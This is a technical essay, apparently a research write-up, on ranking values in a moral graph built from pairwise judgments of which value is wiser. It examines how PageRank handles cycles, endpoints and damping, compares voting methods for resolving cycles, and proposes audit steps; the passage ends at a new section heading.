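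We can explain the difference in terms of b, the score of a value with no incoming edges, such as D, E or F. The cycle starts with 3b of its own and receives 0.85b from each of D and E, which makes 4.7b. The walker leaves the cycle only by jumping, which happens 15% of the time, so score builds up there until it reaches 4.7b/0.15, or 31.3b. G has b of its own and receives 0.85b from F, which makes 1.85b. With a self-loop, score builds up at G in the same way, reaching 12.3b. Under the random-jump rule, the walker always jumps away from G at the next step, so G's score stays at 1.85b.

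A random jump from G has the same effect as adding an edge from G to every value in the graph, as if people had judged all of them wiser than G, though nobody had judged any of them wiser. The rule makes sense for the web, where a page without links may be a picture or a document, but in a wiser-than graph it penalises the values that the procedure is meant to find.

The result also depends on whether one compares individual values or endpoints. With the self-loop, G has the highest score of any single value, 0.264, but the three values in the cycle have a combined score of 0.671. A list of individual values doesn't show this total because the cycle's score is split among its members.

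### The order inside a cycle

PageRank puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C, yet people judged B wiser than A and C wiser than B. Any order of the three must contradict at least one vote in the cycle. The order C, B, A would contradict only one, while PageRank's order contradicts two. A comes first because D and E both lead to it. Their score enters the cycle at A and fades a little as it passes to B and then C. The order therefore reflects where outside values join the cycle and doesn't show which of its members people think wiser.

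Without D and E, the three values would have equal scores, because each would receive all of one neighbour's outgoing score and pass its own to the next. The size of the majorities would not change this. Todd and Volić point out that a candidate who loses only once passes on the same amount whether the loss was narrow or heavy. They add self-loops that depend on the margins to break such ties.

Equal scores are a reasonable way to report a cycle, but three values that nobody has compared also receive equal scores. A reader who sees a three-way tie at the top of a list cannot tell whether the judgments form a cycle or nobody compared the values.

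### When the winner is not an endpoint

PageRank can rank a value above the ones that people judged wiser than it, even in a graph with no cycles. Take four values and three edges, W→X, X→Y and X→Z. With random jumps and a damping factor of 0.85, X scores 0.288, Y and Z score 0.278 each, and W scores 0.156. X ranks first, although people judged Y and Z wiser than X and judged nothing wiser than either of these endpoints. The same happens at every damping factor between 0 and 1, because PageRank divides X's score between Y and Z, and neither receives enough to overtake X.

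A value with a single successor can also outscore that successor, but more values must lead to it. With a damping factor of 0.85, if seven values lead directly to X and X's only edge goes to Y, X narrowly outscores Y. With six, Y scores higher. Self-loops on the endpoints prevent both reversals. In the four-value graph, they raise Y and Z to 0.447 each and lower X to 0.069.

These reversals are possible because a value's score does not fall when people judge another value wiser. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) proves that PageRank is the only measure that satisfies six simple properties. One of them is that removing an edge can change the scores only of values reachable from the edge's starting point. If X is on no cycle, deleting the votes that rank Y and Z above it does not change X's score, apart from a rescaling that affects all values equally.

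This could also happen in the trial's graph. After the researchers ignored the cycle's edges, every endpoint was a single value with no outgoing edge, like Y and Z. If the random-jump rule applies, some winning values may have edges leading to values that people judged wiser. Anyone with the list of edges can check this in a few minutes.

*PageRank as a Weak Tournament Solution* (Brandt and Fischer, 2007), a paper in voting theory, adapts PageRank to choosing winners from pairwise comparisons and proves that its winners always lie in the Schwartz set, the union of all the endpoints. The four-value graph shows that this guarantee does not extend to the ordinary formula with damping and random jumps. Brandt and Fischer also found that PageRank's winners may not overlap with those of most other methods, and that PageRank lacks several standard properties.

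Todd and Volić report that their variant put the Condorcet winner first in every real contest that had one. But voters in those contests ranked most of the options, so nearly every pair had an edge. In such a graph, a Condorcet winner receives an edge from every other option, while a wise value in a sparse moral graph may receive only one.

### What the axioms leave out

Another of Was and Skibski's properties is that copying all of a value's outgoing edges any number of times changes no scores. This suits the web, where it stops people from gaining influence by posting the same link a thousand times. Was and Skibski use tennis to show why it suits contests badly. Researchers have ranked tennis players by drawing an edge from the loser of each match to the winner. In such a ranking, the top player would still come first if all their defeats were multiplied by 1,000.

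The moral graph has the same weakness. Suppose the only edge leaving X goes to Y. X passes the same amount to Y whether people judged Y wiser by 15 votes to 0 or by 8 to 7. Weighting edges by the number of votes doesn't help, because PageRank uses only each edge's share of a value's outgoing weight, and here the edge to Y has all of it.

The earlier axioms that Altman and Tennenholtz published in 2005 are of little use for graphs with several endpoints. Was and Skibski explain that these axioms cover a simpler score without damping, which works only if every value can be reached from every other. A moral graph that met this condition would be a single strongly connected component, so its only endpoint would contain every value.

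### How several endpoints share the score

Damping was partly meant to handle graphs with several endpoints. Masuyama (2025), in *PureRank*, explains that without damping, a graph with more than one closed component has no unique set of scores. Masuyama's closed components are terminal components, except that a single value counts only if it has a self-loop. In the seven-value example with a self-loop on G, when d is exactly 1, any split of the score between the cycle and G satisfies the formula, including all of it going to either one.

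If d instead approaches 1 from below, the scores settle on one particular split. Avrachenkov and colleagues derive it. Each endpoint's share has two parts. The first is the endpoint's own fraction of all the values. The second is the fraction of values that lie outside every endpoint, multiplied by the chance that a walker who starts at a random one of them ends up in this endpoint. For the seven values, with a self-loop on G, this gives

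- {A,B,C}: 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, because D and E lead to the cycle
- {G}: 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, because F leads to G

Each member of the cycle ends with 5/21, or 0.238, less than G's 0.286. If E had edges to both A and G, its 1/7 would be split equally between the two endpoints. Under the random-jump rule, the walker no longer gets stuck at G, so the entire score ends up in the cycle and G's score falls to 0.

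A sink, or value with no outgoing edge, keeps at least its starting score if it traps score. So if there are two or more such sinks and every option starts with an equal share, as in Todd and Volić's paper, no sink can end with all the score. Todd and Volić are therefore wrong to write in a footnote that only one sink will receive all the score, and that which one depends on the starting scores and the graph. They add that the situation does not arise in voting and can be ignored, but it is normal in a sparse moral graph.

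An endpoint's share therefore depends on how many cards lead to it, which depends on how finely the makers divided people's values into cards. D and E each have a single edge, to A. If the makers merge them as duplicates and give the six remaining cards equal starting weights, G's limiting share rises from 2/7 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their mind about G.

Under Was and Skibski's axioms, merging two values that have the same outgoing edges leaves all other scores unchanged, provided the merged card keeps their combined starting weight. Giving the merged card a starting weight of 2/7 would therefore keep G's share at 2/7. Standard software gives every card the same weight by default, so the makers have to set this themselves.

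### Whether endpoints get too much

Avrachenkov and colleagues measured how much score endpoints receive in two samples of the web, of about 319,000 and 764,000 pages. They used the random-jump rule, so the endpoints that kept score were groups of pages linking only to one another. These groups, together with the few pages that led only to them, made up 5.6% of the first sample and 0.5% of the second. At a damping factor of 0.85, their share of the score was 1.95 times their share of the pages in the first sample and 3.44 times in the second.

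*Distribution of PageRank Mass Among Principle Components of the Web* (2007) regards this as unfair because it rewards people for building dead ends, and recommends a damping factor of about 1/2. It adds that people searching the web rarely click more than two links deep.

An endpoint in a moral graph is meant to be the wisest value found so far, so it should score highly. The complaint about fairness therefore does not apply as it does on the web, where a dead end is often an accident or a trick. The problem is that PageRank treats different kinds of endpoint unequally. Under the random-jump rule with a damping factor of 0.85, the cycle in the seven-value example receives 2.0 times its proportional share, while G receives 0.36 times its share. A procedure meant to find agreement then favours the cycle, whose values people could not put in order.

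The argument about short paths carries over better. People who endorse one step have not necessarily endorsed the five that might follow, and a lower damping factor limits how far their votes travel.

### How the ranking changes with d

The choice of d can also change the winner:

| d | A, random jump | G, random jump | A, self-loop | G, self-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.120 | 0.224 | 0.214 |
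| 0.85 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.237 | 0.264 |
| 0.95 | 0.324 | 0.019 | 0.238 | 0.279 |
| approaching 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.238 | 0.286 |

With the self-loop, G scores higher than A when d is above 0.618, because G does not share its score with other members of a cycle. At lower values of d, A scores higher because the direct support it receives from D and E matters more.

Changing the damping factor, d, also changes the order of pages in large graphs. Son, Christensen and colleagues (2012), in *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor*, studied all 281,903 pages of Stanford University's website. Raising d from 0.85 to 0.95 reversed the order of about 4% of all pairs of pages, and some of the 50 highest pages changed rank by a factor of up to three. The three pages with the highest scores changed places when d was about 0.55 and 0.75.

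Such reversals can happen without several endpoints. Son and colleagues built a network of ten nodes, all in one strongly connected component, in which one node ranked first only when d was below about 0.7. The network had two tightly linked groups with few edges between them, and when d was high the walker stayed inside one group for long periods. A large cycle of values with a few crossing edges could behave the same way.

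In the worst case, the order of the top-ranked nodes is almost arbitrary. Masuyama cites networks in which these nodes pass through every possible order as the damping factor d moves between 0.84999 and 0.85001. Mathematicians designed those networks to be extreme, so a moral graph may not be this sensitive, but they show that a small change in d is not always harmless.

There is no particular reason to use the usual damping factor of 0.85 here. Avrachenkov and colleagues describe it as a compromise, because higher factors seemed to reflect the web's structure better but took much longer to compute. On a graph of 85 values, PageRank takes a fraction of a second with any factor. Son and colleagues found that the ranking of the Stanford pages was most stable at about 0.65, but they do not know whether this holds for other networks.

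Masuyama's PureRank avoids the choice. It separates values into those in closed components, those with no outgoing edges and all the rest, scores each group on its own, and then adds what flows from the rest into the other two groups. In the seven-value example, A scores 0.286, G 0.214, B and C 0.143 each, and D, E and F 0.071 each. G's score is the same with or without a self-loop, so the method also removes the dependence on the dangling rule. It still ranks A above B only because D and E lead to A, and its scores still depend on the number of cards. Masuyama recommends PureRank as a neutral reference for judging other scores, and it is sensible to use it that way here.

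### How the questions affect the scores

Even with a good rule and a well-chosen d, PageRank can use only the edges in the graph. On the Stanford website, Son and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between a page's score and its number of incoming links. Anyone who writes a web page can link to any other page, but in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial, a value could receive an incoming edge only if GPT-4 wrote a story in which somebody moved to that value. A value with no such story would have the lowest possible score, however wise people might have thought it.

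Asking more questions can also lower a value's rank without anyone judging it less favourably. In the seven-value example, nobody has compared D or E with B. Suppose the makers now ask for those comparisons, and everyone judges B wiser than both. PageRank then divides the scores of D and E between A and B. Under the random-jump rule, B rises to 0.297 and A falls to 0.289. B takes first place, even though people still judge A wiser than D and E, and none of the new votes concern A.

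This happens because PageRank splits each value's score among its outgoing edges. Was and Skibski contrast it with measures such as Katz centrality, which passes the full score along every edge. They consider splitting more reasonable for something that follows one connection at a time, like a person browsing the web. Klingefjord and colleagues' comparison with referrals fits this if everyone names one person. But someone who judges both A and B wiser than D has made two full judgments, so the case for splitting D's score is weaker in a moral graph. Katz centrality, however, may have no valid solution at a given damping factor when a graph contains dense cycles.

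The direction of GPT-4's stories also matters, because the kinds of value they tended to favour would collect more incoming edges. The graph's makers could test for this by running PageRank on the stories alone, with an edge for each proposed move and no votes. If this ranking closely matched the final one, participants would have confirmed GPT-4's order but added little to it.

### What to publish beside the ranking

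Whoever publishes a PageRank list should also publish the strongly connected components of the graph in each context. For every endpoint, they should list the member values and their combined score, so readers can see whether a high-ranking value stands alone or belongs to a cycle. They should also mark any value that scores higher than a value people judged wiser. This would flag A and B in the seven-value example and the winner in the four-value example.

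The makers should state the rule for dangling nodes and give the results under both random jumps and self-loops. They should say whether cards start with equal weights and how merging affected those weights. They should also run the ranking over a range of damping factors, such as 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and report where the top value changes. For the seven-value graph, they would report that A leads at every setting under random jumps, and that with self-loops G takes over at a damping factor between 0.60 and 0.65.

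## Ways to handle a cycle once it is found

After finding a cycle, a graph's makers can work out an order from the votes they already have, leave the cycle in the graph as a tie, collect new judgments, or let different people's models follow different values. Each option suits cycles with certain causes and does harm when used on others.

### One cycle, five methods

Suppose 40 people compare each pair of the values X, Y and Z in a single context and judge which is wiser. Y beats X by 26 votes to 14, Z beats Y by 24 to 16, and X beats Z by 21 to 18, with one person unsure. The votes form the cycle X→Y→Z→X, with margins of 12, 8 and 3.

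Five methods for getting an order out of such votes give these results:

| Method | Result | What it takes the cycle to be |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle | Z first, then Y, then X | Noise: the weakest majority is the one to doubt |
| Circulation removal | Margins of 9, 5 and 0, so Z first, then Y, then X | A tie |
| BallotRank without damping | Z 0.350, Y 0.334, X 0.317 | A near-tie that the margins can break |
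| HodgeRank | Z 1.67, Y 1.33, X −3.00, with 81% of the squared margins cyclic | Possibly a real conflict |

All the methods rank Z first, but a small change in the votes can make them disagree. If two people switch from preferring Z to preferring Y, Z's lead over Y falls from 8 votes to 4. The methods in the first two rows still rank Z first, while BallotRank and HodgeRank now rank Y first.

### Discarding the weakest edge

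Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the edges from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each edge unless that edge would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts X→Y and Y→Z and then rejects Z→X.

Split Cycle marks the edge with the smallest margin in every cycle, and then discards all the marked edges together. Holliday and Kelley give an equivalent test that avoids listing the cycles. An edge is discarded if a path leads from its end back to its start and every margin on that path is at least as large as the edge's own.

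The two methods can disagree when cycles overlap. Holliday and Kelley give an example with four options, treated here as values J, K, L and M. J beats L, L beats K, and M beats both K and L, all by large margins. K beats J by 3, and J beats M by 1. Ranked Pairs accepts the four large wins, rejects K's win over J, and then accepts J's win over M, so J is the only endpoint. Split Cycle discards both narrow wins because each is the weakest in some cycle. J and M then become separate endpoints, although all four values originally formed a single endpoint.

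When more than one option remains, *Split Cycle* suggests choosing among them at random if the decision is urgent, or holding a runoff that lets more people vote. It calls an electorate with a cycle "in a sense incoherent" and argues that the fairest choice is the option with the smallest loss.

Discarding the weakest edge also makes sense if the cycle comes from random error. When equal numbers of people vote on each pair, the narrowest result is the most likely to be wrong. In the example, Z→X would reverse if two people changed their minds, Y→Z if five did, and X→Y if seven did.

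Margins are a poor guide when some pairs have many more votes than others. Suppose three people compare Z with X and all choose X, while 100 people compare Y with Z and choose Z by 54 to 46. The margins are 3 and 8, so both methods would discard the unanimous edge. Yet coin tosses would give X all three votes only about 12% of the time, while they would give Z at least 54 of 100 votes about 24% of the time. Holliday and Kelley also allow the ratio of votes to be used instead of the margin, which would keep the unanimous edge. The makers of a graph as unevenly sampled as the trial's should try both measures.

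Split Cycle has an advantage over Ranked Pairs for a graph that is still growing. If a value is undefeated and people add a card that a majority judges less wise than that value, the value stays undefeated. Ranked Pairs doesn't guarantee this. Both methods can handle clones, which in an election are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. Duplicate cards that the software failed to merge could easily behave like clones.

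If the cycle reflects a real disagreement, the finished graph does not show it. The edge recording that 21 people judged X wiser than Z is gone, and the remaining edges look like a simple chain of improvements. If all the margins are equal, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, Split Cycle discards every edge, and so does the version of Ranked Pairs that keeps an edge only if it survives every way of breaking ties.

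### Cancelling votes that go round in a circle

*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) treats a cycle of votes as a collective tie. If there is one vote for Y over X, one for Z over Y and one for X over Z, each value has one vote for it and one against, so the votes together favour none of them. A circulation is any set of votes in which each value has as many votes for it as against it, and the method removes circulations until no cycle is left.

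In the example, every edge in the cycle has a margin of at least 3 votes. Subtracting 3 from each edge leaves X→Y with 9, Y→Z with 5 and Z→X with 0. The order is the same as under Ranked Pairs, but X→Y and Y→Z have smaller margins because the part of their support that belonged to the cycle has been removed.

That calculation first cancels opposing votes on each pair, which Atkinson and colleagues suggest as an extension. Their main algorithm starts with all 119 votes and removes as many as possible. Across both of its comparisons, X has 9 more votes against it than for it, while Y has 4 more for it than against and Z has 5 more. Removing a circulation cannot change these balances. The smallest set of votes that preserves them is four for Y over X and five for Z over X, so the algorithm removes the other 110. Y and Z end up above X with no order between them. The five votes for Z leave an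 edge from X to Z, although more people judged X the wiser of the two.

Two cycles may depend on the same vote. Atkinson and colleagues handle this by averaging over the largest possible removals, which always produces a single, consistent partial order. They show that removing as few votes as possible doesn't guarantee a single order, because two equally small removals can rank the same pair in opposite ways.

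Cancelling suits a cycle that is a real tie, such as one among interchangeable values. It is less convincing when the votes come from people who disagree. Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes cancel out completely, although each has a firm opinion.

### BallotRank

Todd and Volić designed BallotRank to break the ties that plain PageRank leaves in an isolated cycle. In their version, the walker lingers at values that win heavily and lose narrowly. The method has three steps:

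1. Give each edge a weight equal to its margin.
2. Give each value a self-loop equal to its share of all the winning margins in the graph.
3. Run PageRank, with the walker choosing among a value's outgoing edges and its self-loop in proportion to their weights.

In the example, the winning margins add up to 23. Z won by 8, so its self-loop has a weight of 8/23, or 0.35, and its edge to X has a weight of 3. A walker at Z therefore stays there 10% of the time, compared with 6% at Y and 1% at X. The three scores, which would otherwise be equal, become 0.350 for Z, 0.334 for Y and 0.317 for X.

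The order within an isolated cycle depends on the ratio of each value's winning margin to its losing margin. The ratios are 2.7 for Z, 1.5 for Y and 0.25 for X. If Z's lead over Y falls to 4, Y moves ahead of Z because Y's ratio rises to 3 and Z's drops to 1.3. Y's large win over X can therefore make up for its loss to Z, which can never happen here under Ranked Pairs or Split Cycle.

The gaps between the scores are a poor measure of how secure the order is. If ten times as many people voted in the same proportions, the evidence would be much stronger, but the scores would move closer together, to 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. This happens because the margins grow with the number of voters while the self-loops always add up to 1.

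BallotRank also has two faults that matter for values cards. Todd and Volić give an example in which adding a clone of the winning candidate makes a different candidate win, so a missed duplicate card could change the result. In another of their examples, two voters move a candidate up their ballots and that candidate falls from second place to third.

Todd and Volić report that BallotRank picked the same winner as Ranked Pairs and two similar methods in only six of 16 real elections with no Condorcet winner. The true figure is at least seven, because their table wrongly lists Worlobah as the Minneapolis winner under the other methods. By their own margins, the weakest edge in the cycle is Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab. Dropping that edge makes Arab the winner, as under BallotRank. The comparison can't show whether the frequent disagreement is a strength, because Todd and Volić have no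 independent measure of which winner was best. They regard it as one because BallotRank uses more of the information in the votes.

### Measuring how much of the vote is cyclic

HodgeRank produces an order and also measures how badly that order fits the votes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose a score for each value so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the margins. For the example, this means minimising

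(y − x − 12)² + (z − y − 8)² + (x − z − 3)²

where x, y and z are the scores. With the average score set to zero, the solution is x = −3, y = 1.33 and z = 1.67. Each margin then splits into a part that the scores explain and a part that goes round the cycle:

| Edge | Margin | Explained by the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y | 12 | 4.33 | 7.67 |
| Y→Z | 8 | 0.33 | 7.67 |
| Z→X | 3 | −4.67 | 7.67 |

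The squared cyclic parts add up to 176 and the squared margins to 217, so the cycle accounts for 81% of the total. Z leads Y by only a third of a vote, and one person switching from Z to Y would put Y first. X's last place is much less likely to change.

Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They conclude that no reasonable overall ranking exists if this part is large, but they stress that such cycles need not be errors. Of the five methods, only HodgeRank provides a way to tell when its own ranking may be meaningless.

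The warning needs a baseline, because any cycle of three values has a cyclic share above one third, and three equal margins give 100%. By that standard, 81% is high but not extraordinary. In a sparse graph, a low share can be falsely reassuring. A graph without loops always has a cyclic share of zero, because its margins cannot conflict. If the trial's graph is in one piece, it has 16 independent loops, and purely random margins would give an average cyclic share of only 16%.

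The method can also separate cycles within triangles of compared values from cycles around longer loops. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets' preferences may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. The broad ranking is then reliable even though the order within each group isn't. If similar values form triangles in a moral graph, its makers could trust the order of values far apart in the ranking and treat close ones as tied. With few triangles, most of the cyclic part would come from longer loops, and even the broad order would be in doubt.

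All five methods need at least the margin for each edge. Without the margins, every edge in a cycle looks equally strong, so the graph's makers can only delete the cycle or keep it.

### Deleting a cycle or shrinking it

Klingefjord and colleagues in effect deleted the cycle in their graph by ignoring all its edges. This can increase the number of endpoints. The seven-value example has two endpoints, the cycle {A,B,C} and {G}. Deleting the cycle's edges leaves only D→A, E→A and F→G, so the graph then has four endpoints: A, B, C and G.

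A reader would see four separate kinds of wisdom but not the dispute about three of them. Klingefjord and colleagues call a graph with such gaps pluralistic, but in this graph the deletion created the gaps.

Deletion also changes the ranking. With random jumps and a damping factor of 0.85, A now scores 0.283, G scores 0.194, and the other five values score 0.105 each. Before the deletion, B and C ranked just behind A. Now they tie with D, E and F, although people judged B wiser than A and A wiser than D. A leads clearly because the judgments that it is wiser than D and E remain, while the judgment that B is wiser than A was deleted.

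The alternative is to merge the cycle's three values, A, B and C, into a single point. D and E then lead to {A,B,C} and F leads to G, so the graph still has two endpoints. This removes only the edges inside the cycle, which the graph's makers can print next to the point, along with the votes.

Deleting the edges presents the three values as unranked, while shrinking the cycle presents them as tied. Holliday and Kelley explain why this difference can matter later, even if both descriptions leave the same options open. If a group judges the options equally good, it may be justified in choosing one at random, but if it has no ranking, it may do better to deliberate further. The makers should therefore label a shrunken cycle as unresolved until they know that its values are interchangeable. Meanwhile, a model that reaches such an endpoint could ask the user which of the three considerations matters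 most.

Shrinking works badly when the cycle is due to a mistake. For example, people might clearly judge each value in a chain of ten wiser than the one before, while one more edge, decided by 8 votes to 7, runs from the top value back to the bottom one. Shrinking this cycle would treat all ten values as tied and hide nine clear judgments because of one doubtful one. Split Cycle works better here because it removes only the doubtful edge.

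### What the makers of the moral graph advise

Klingefjord and colleagues admit that their process "has no answer" for cycles that come from win-lose conflicts. They suggest either separate personalised models or another method of choosing, such as voting.

The August 2023 design from the Meaning Alignment Institute was harsher. It called for removing the "related edges" and erasing the related votes, but did not define "related". If it means every edge that touches a member of the cycle, only F→G would remain in the seven-value example. A, B, C, D and E would become isolated points, so the graph would have six endpoints, including G.

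Erasing the votes goes further. In that design, people also voted on which values a model should consider at all when answering a given prompt. Without those votes, the record would no longer show that anyone had found A, B or C worth considering. It would also be harder to take up the dispute through a better-suited process, because whoever ran it would need to know which values people disagreed about and how many took each side.

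### Matching new questions to the cause

When existing votes can't settle a cycle, the makers need new judgments or a different kind of decision. What they should try first depends on their diagnosis:

| Cause of the cycle | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Too few votes on an edge | More votes on the weakest edge |
| Different people judged different edges | One random group that judges every edge |
| Two cards merged by mistake | Separate the cards and ask again |
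| Several situations under one label | Narrower contexts |
| Interchangeable values | Shrink the cycle to a tie |
| Values that each protect something the others neglect | A balancing value |
| Groups with opposed interests | Bargaining, a vote or separate models |

The first three remedies correct the data and require little beyond the participants' time. The others can change the graph's recommendations, and each involves a tradeoff.

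### Splitting the context

If people had different situations in mind, the graph's makers can split the context and ask again. In the earlier example of candour, comfort and independence, using separate contexts for bereavement, decisions and unnoticed danger removes the cycle without overruling anyone.

Using three contexts instead of one requires more votes. The three values form three pairs, so asking about every pair in each context takes nine questions. At 15 votes per question, that is 135 votes, or 45 people judging three stories each, compared with 15 people for a single context. If the makers only divide their existing votes among the new contexts, each context will have one edge and one value with no edges, and so two endpoints.

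Splitting a context can also hide a real disagreement. Almost any dispute disappears if the contexts are narrow enough, for example if advice to religious parents and advice to secular parents are treated separately. Such labels may record who holds each value rather than when it applies. A fair test is whether people on both sides of the dispute accept the new boundary and agree about what is wisest in each context. The model must also be able to tell the contexts apart. Someone who hasn't noticed a danger won't mention it, so a model could easily choose comfort when candour is the wiser value in the graph.

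### Looking for a balancing value

Sometimes each value in a cycle covers something that the next one leaves out. In a cycle of candour, comfort and independence, a card that balances all three might describe finding out what the person is ready for, with attention to signs that they want facts, company or room to decide.

A single edge can make the new card the endpoint, so the makers should ask holders of every value in the cycle to compare the card with their own value. They should also ask some people whether moving from the new card back to a value in the cycle would be wiser. If a majority thinks candour is wiser than the new card, the card may join the cycle.

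The new card must also settle the cases that caused the cycle, such as a friend who is in danger and clearly does not want to hear about it. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that looking for statements with broad support can produce principles as empty as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". A balancing value written to end a cycle runs the same risk, because the vaguer it is, the fewer people will object to it.

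A good balancing value is the best outcome for a cycle of this kind, since people keep the values they cared about and learn how to combine them. But the search for one could go on indefinitely, so the graph's makers need to decide in advance how many candidates to try, and keep the cycle as an unresolved tie if none succeeds.

### Votes and bargains

When interests conflict and the makers need one answer, they can hold a vote. A series of majority votes between pairs won't work, because whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. In the opening example, Z wins if people vote on X and Y first and then compare the winner with Z. X wins if they start with Y and Z, and Y wins if they start with Z and X.

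The makers could instead have everyone rank all the values by wisdom at once and apply a rule announced beforehand, such as Split Cycle. This gives a definite answer unless the votes tie, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. Whichever value in a majority cycle wins, more people rank some other value in the cycle above it than below it. People may accept the result as fair, but the makers should record it as a decision rather than a discovery about wisdom.

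A vote also exposes minorities to the danger the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to avoid. Bargaining can protect them better because every group must consent. In the earlier budget example, a majority would choose A's plan, which gives 60% to A, 40% to B and nothing to C, over an equal split. C would not consent to that plan, so a bargain among all three groups could end in equal shares.

Klingefjord and colleagues rule out bargaining as a general way to align AI because participants would have to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, which limits how many can take part. The objection is weaker for a single cycle among a few organised groups. It remains serious when the people affected have nobody to speak for them, or when only one side can comfortably wait. Bargaining then favours the stronger side, much as voting favours the larger one.

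### Separate personalised models

Personalised models avoid the need for a common answer. Ana's model could follow independence, Ben's could follow candour and Cleo's could follow comfort, so each person would get the value they consider wisest. This works well if the choice mainly affects the person who made it, as with how a model should talk to them when they are upset.

Offering a separate model for each value in the cycle and letting users choose does not work when other people bear the consequences. A parent may want a model that favours discipline, but the child has to live with the advice. If three groups disagree about how to divide a budget, giving each group a model that supports its preferred division would improve their arguments without resolving the disagreement.

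Personalisation also conflicts with the reason for building the graph. In the post that introduced it, the Meaning Alignment Institute warned of an arms race between models tuned to serve one side, such as Republican and Democratic models each built to rile up their own party's supporters and wear down the other's. It wanted widely shared models that could broker peace. If every cycle led to another set of separate models, no shared model would remain for the most divisive questions.

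People would also lose a chance to learn, because someone whose model always starts from their favourite value may never see the card that would have changed their mind. The makers can reduce this loss by personalising only the context that contains the cycle and keeping the rest of the graph shared. Users could then read all the values in the cycle and choose among them, instead of having a model infer a choice from their politics or religion.

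Separate models won't help a person whose own judgments go in a circle, as in the earlier example of honesty, respect and patience, because a graph built from that person's votes alone will contain the same cycle. They may need a narrower context or a better value, or they may have to accept that they will sometimes have to tell their model which of the three to follow.

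## How to tell genuine divergence from missing data and error

The right remedy for a cycle depends on its cause, and so does the right response to separate endpoints. Divergence is genuine if the cycle or the endpoints remain after the graph's makers have asked the missing comparisons and ruled out voting error and mixed contexts. An audit can check this in eight steps:

1. Find the components in each context from the raw votes, before any filter.
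2. For each pair of endpoints, go through the pairs of values between them and record why each has no edge.
3. Ask the missing pairs in both directions, with the same judges where possible.
4. Rebuild the graph for each subgroup of participants.
5. Resample the participants and count how often each endpoint and cycle returns.
6. Vary the share of the votes that an edge needs.
7. Narrow the context and ask again.
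8. Offer candidate balancing values to people on both sides.

Steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 need only the votes that the makers already have. The new questions in step 3 should still be asked early, because reanalyzing those votes can't answer them.

### How often voting error misleads

The 100 edges in the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues had at most 15 votes each on average. As in the earlier example, if true support is 60%, the chance q that 15 random votes give the wrong majority is 21%.

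Suppose the true order of three values, from least to most wise, is X, Y, Z, with the same support for each pair. The votes form a false cycle if only the edge between X and Z is wrong, or if only the other two edges are wrong. The chance of this is q(1 − q)² + q²(1 − q) = q(1 − q), or 17%.

| True support | Wrong majority, 15 votes | False cycle, 15 votes | Wrong majority, 101 votes | False cycle, 101 votes |
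|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| 60% | 21% | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| 70% | 5% | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Collecting 101 votes on each of 100 edges would take 10,100 answers, or about 3,370 people judging three stories each.

Error creates false endpoints as easily as false cycles. Suppose nobody compares X with Z. If voting errors reverse the edge between X and Y but not the one between Y and Z, Y leads to both X and Z. The graph then has two endpoints, although the three values have a true order. The chance of this is again q(1 − q).

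Such errors become likely over a whole graph. With 60% support and 15 votes per edge, a graph with 16 separate triangles would contain 2.7 false cycles on average, and at least one 95% of the time. The trial found only one small cycle. This may be because most of its edges had stronger support, few of its loops were triangles, or a rejected story did not count as a vote for the reverse edge.

Error can also hide a real divergence. Suppose people are evenly split on a pair of values, and an edge needs two thirds of 15 votes. Chance then produces an edge in one direction or the other 30% of the time. An endpoint of three values and another of four have 12 pairs between them, and an edge on any one of those pairs removes an endpoint. If people were evenly split on all 12 pairs, chance would produce at least one edge between the endpoints 99% of the time. With 101 votes per pair, this would happen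 less than 1% of the time. Makers who keep asking until an edge appears will find convergence whether or not it exists, so they should fix the list of pairs and the number of votes in advance.

### From raw votes to new questions

Filters may already have removed contested pairs and loops from the published edges, so an auditor needs every answer, including "unsure" and "unrelated", with its context and an anonymous label for the person who gave it. For each context, the auditor draws an edge for every majority, however narrow, and finds the components. Repeating this with only the edges that passed the filters shows which endpoints exist because of the filters.

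A disagreement that disappeared during the interviews will not show up even in the raw votes. In August 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute warned that its chatbot might steer people by inspiring them with cards that do not represent their true position. Someone should therefore compare a sample of the transcripts with the finished cards.

For each pair of endpoints, the auditor then notes which pairs of values between them nobody judged, which had too few votes, which most people called parallel or were unsure about, and which split the voters. Collecting votes on only these pairs takes far fewer people than completing the whole graph. Ten endpoints of one value each have 45 pairs between them, so 101 votes on every pair would take 1,515 people judging three stories each. Doing the same for all 3,570 pairs among 85 values would take about 120,000 people.

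The trial's sample story shows why the new questions should be asked in both directions. The narrator used to rely on routines but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then a conversation about astronomy led to hours of research that needed no discipline. The reverse story would be just as easy to write, with someone dropping one enthusiasm after another until a routine lets them master the subject they love.

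If most people accept the move from X to Y and reject the move back, the edge is fairly secure. If most accept both, the stories may have persuaded them, or the context may cover some situations where Y is wiser and others where X is. If most reject both, they probably regard the values as parallel or interchangeable.

Reversing the story does not remove all of its influence, because a language model may write a better case for one direction. Using several stories by different writers for each direction would help, as would asking some people to compare the two cards without a story. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 people that the way researchers ask can reverse which of two actions people judge more moral. An edge that appears under only one way of asking should therefore stay provisional.

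Using the same judges for every pair prevents cycles that arise only because different people judged different pairs. But someone who has just accepted a story may reject its reverse only to seem consistent, so unrelated stories should come between the two.

### Comparing subgroups

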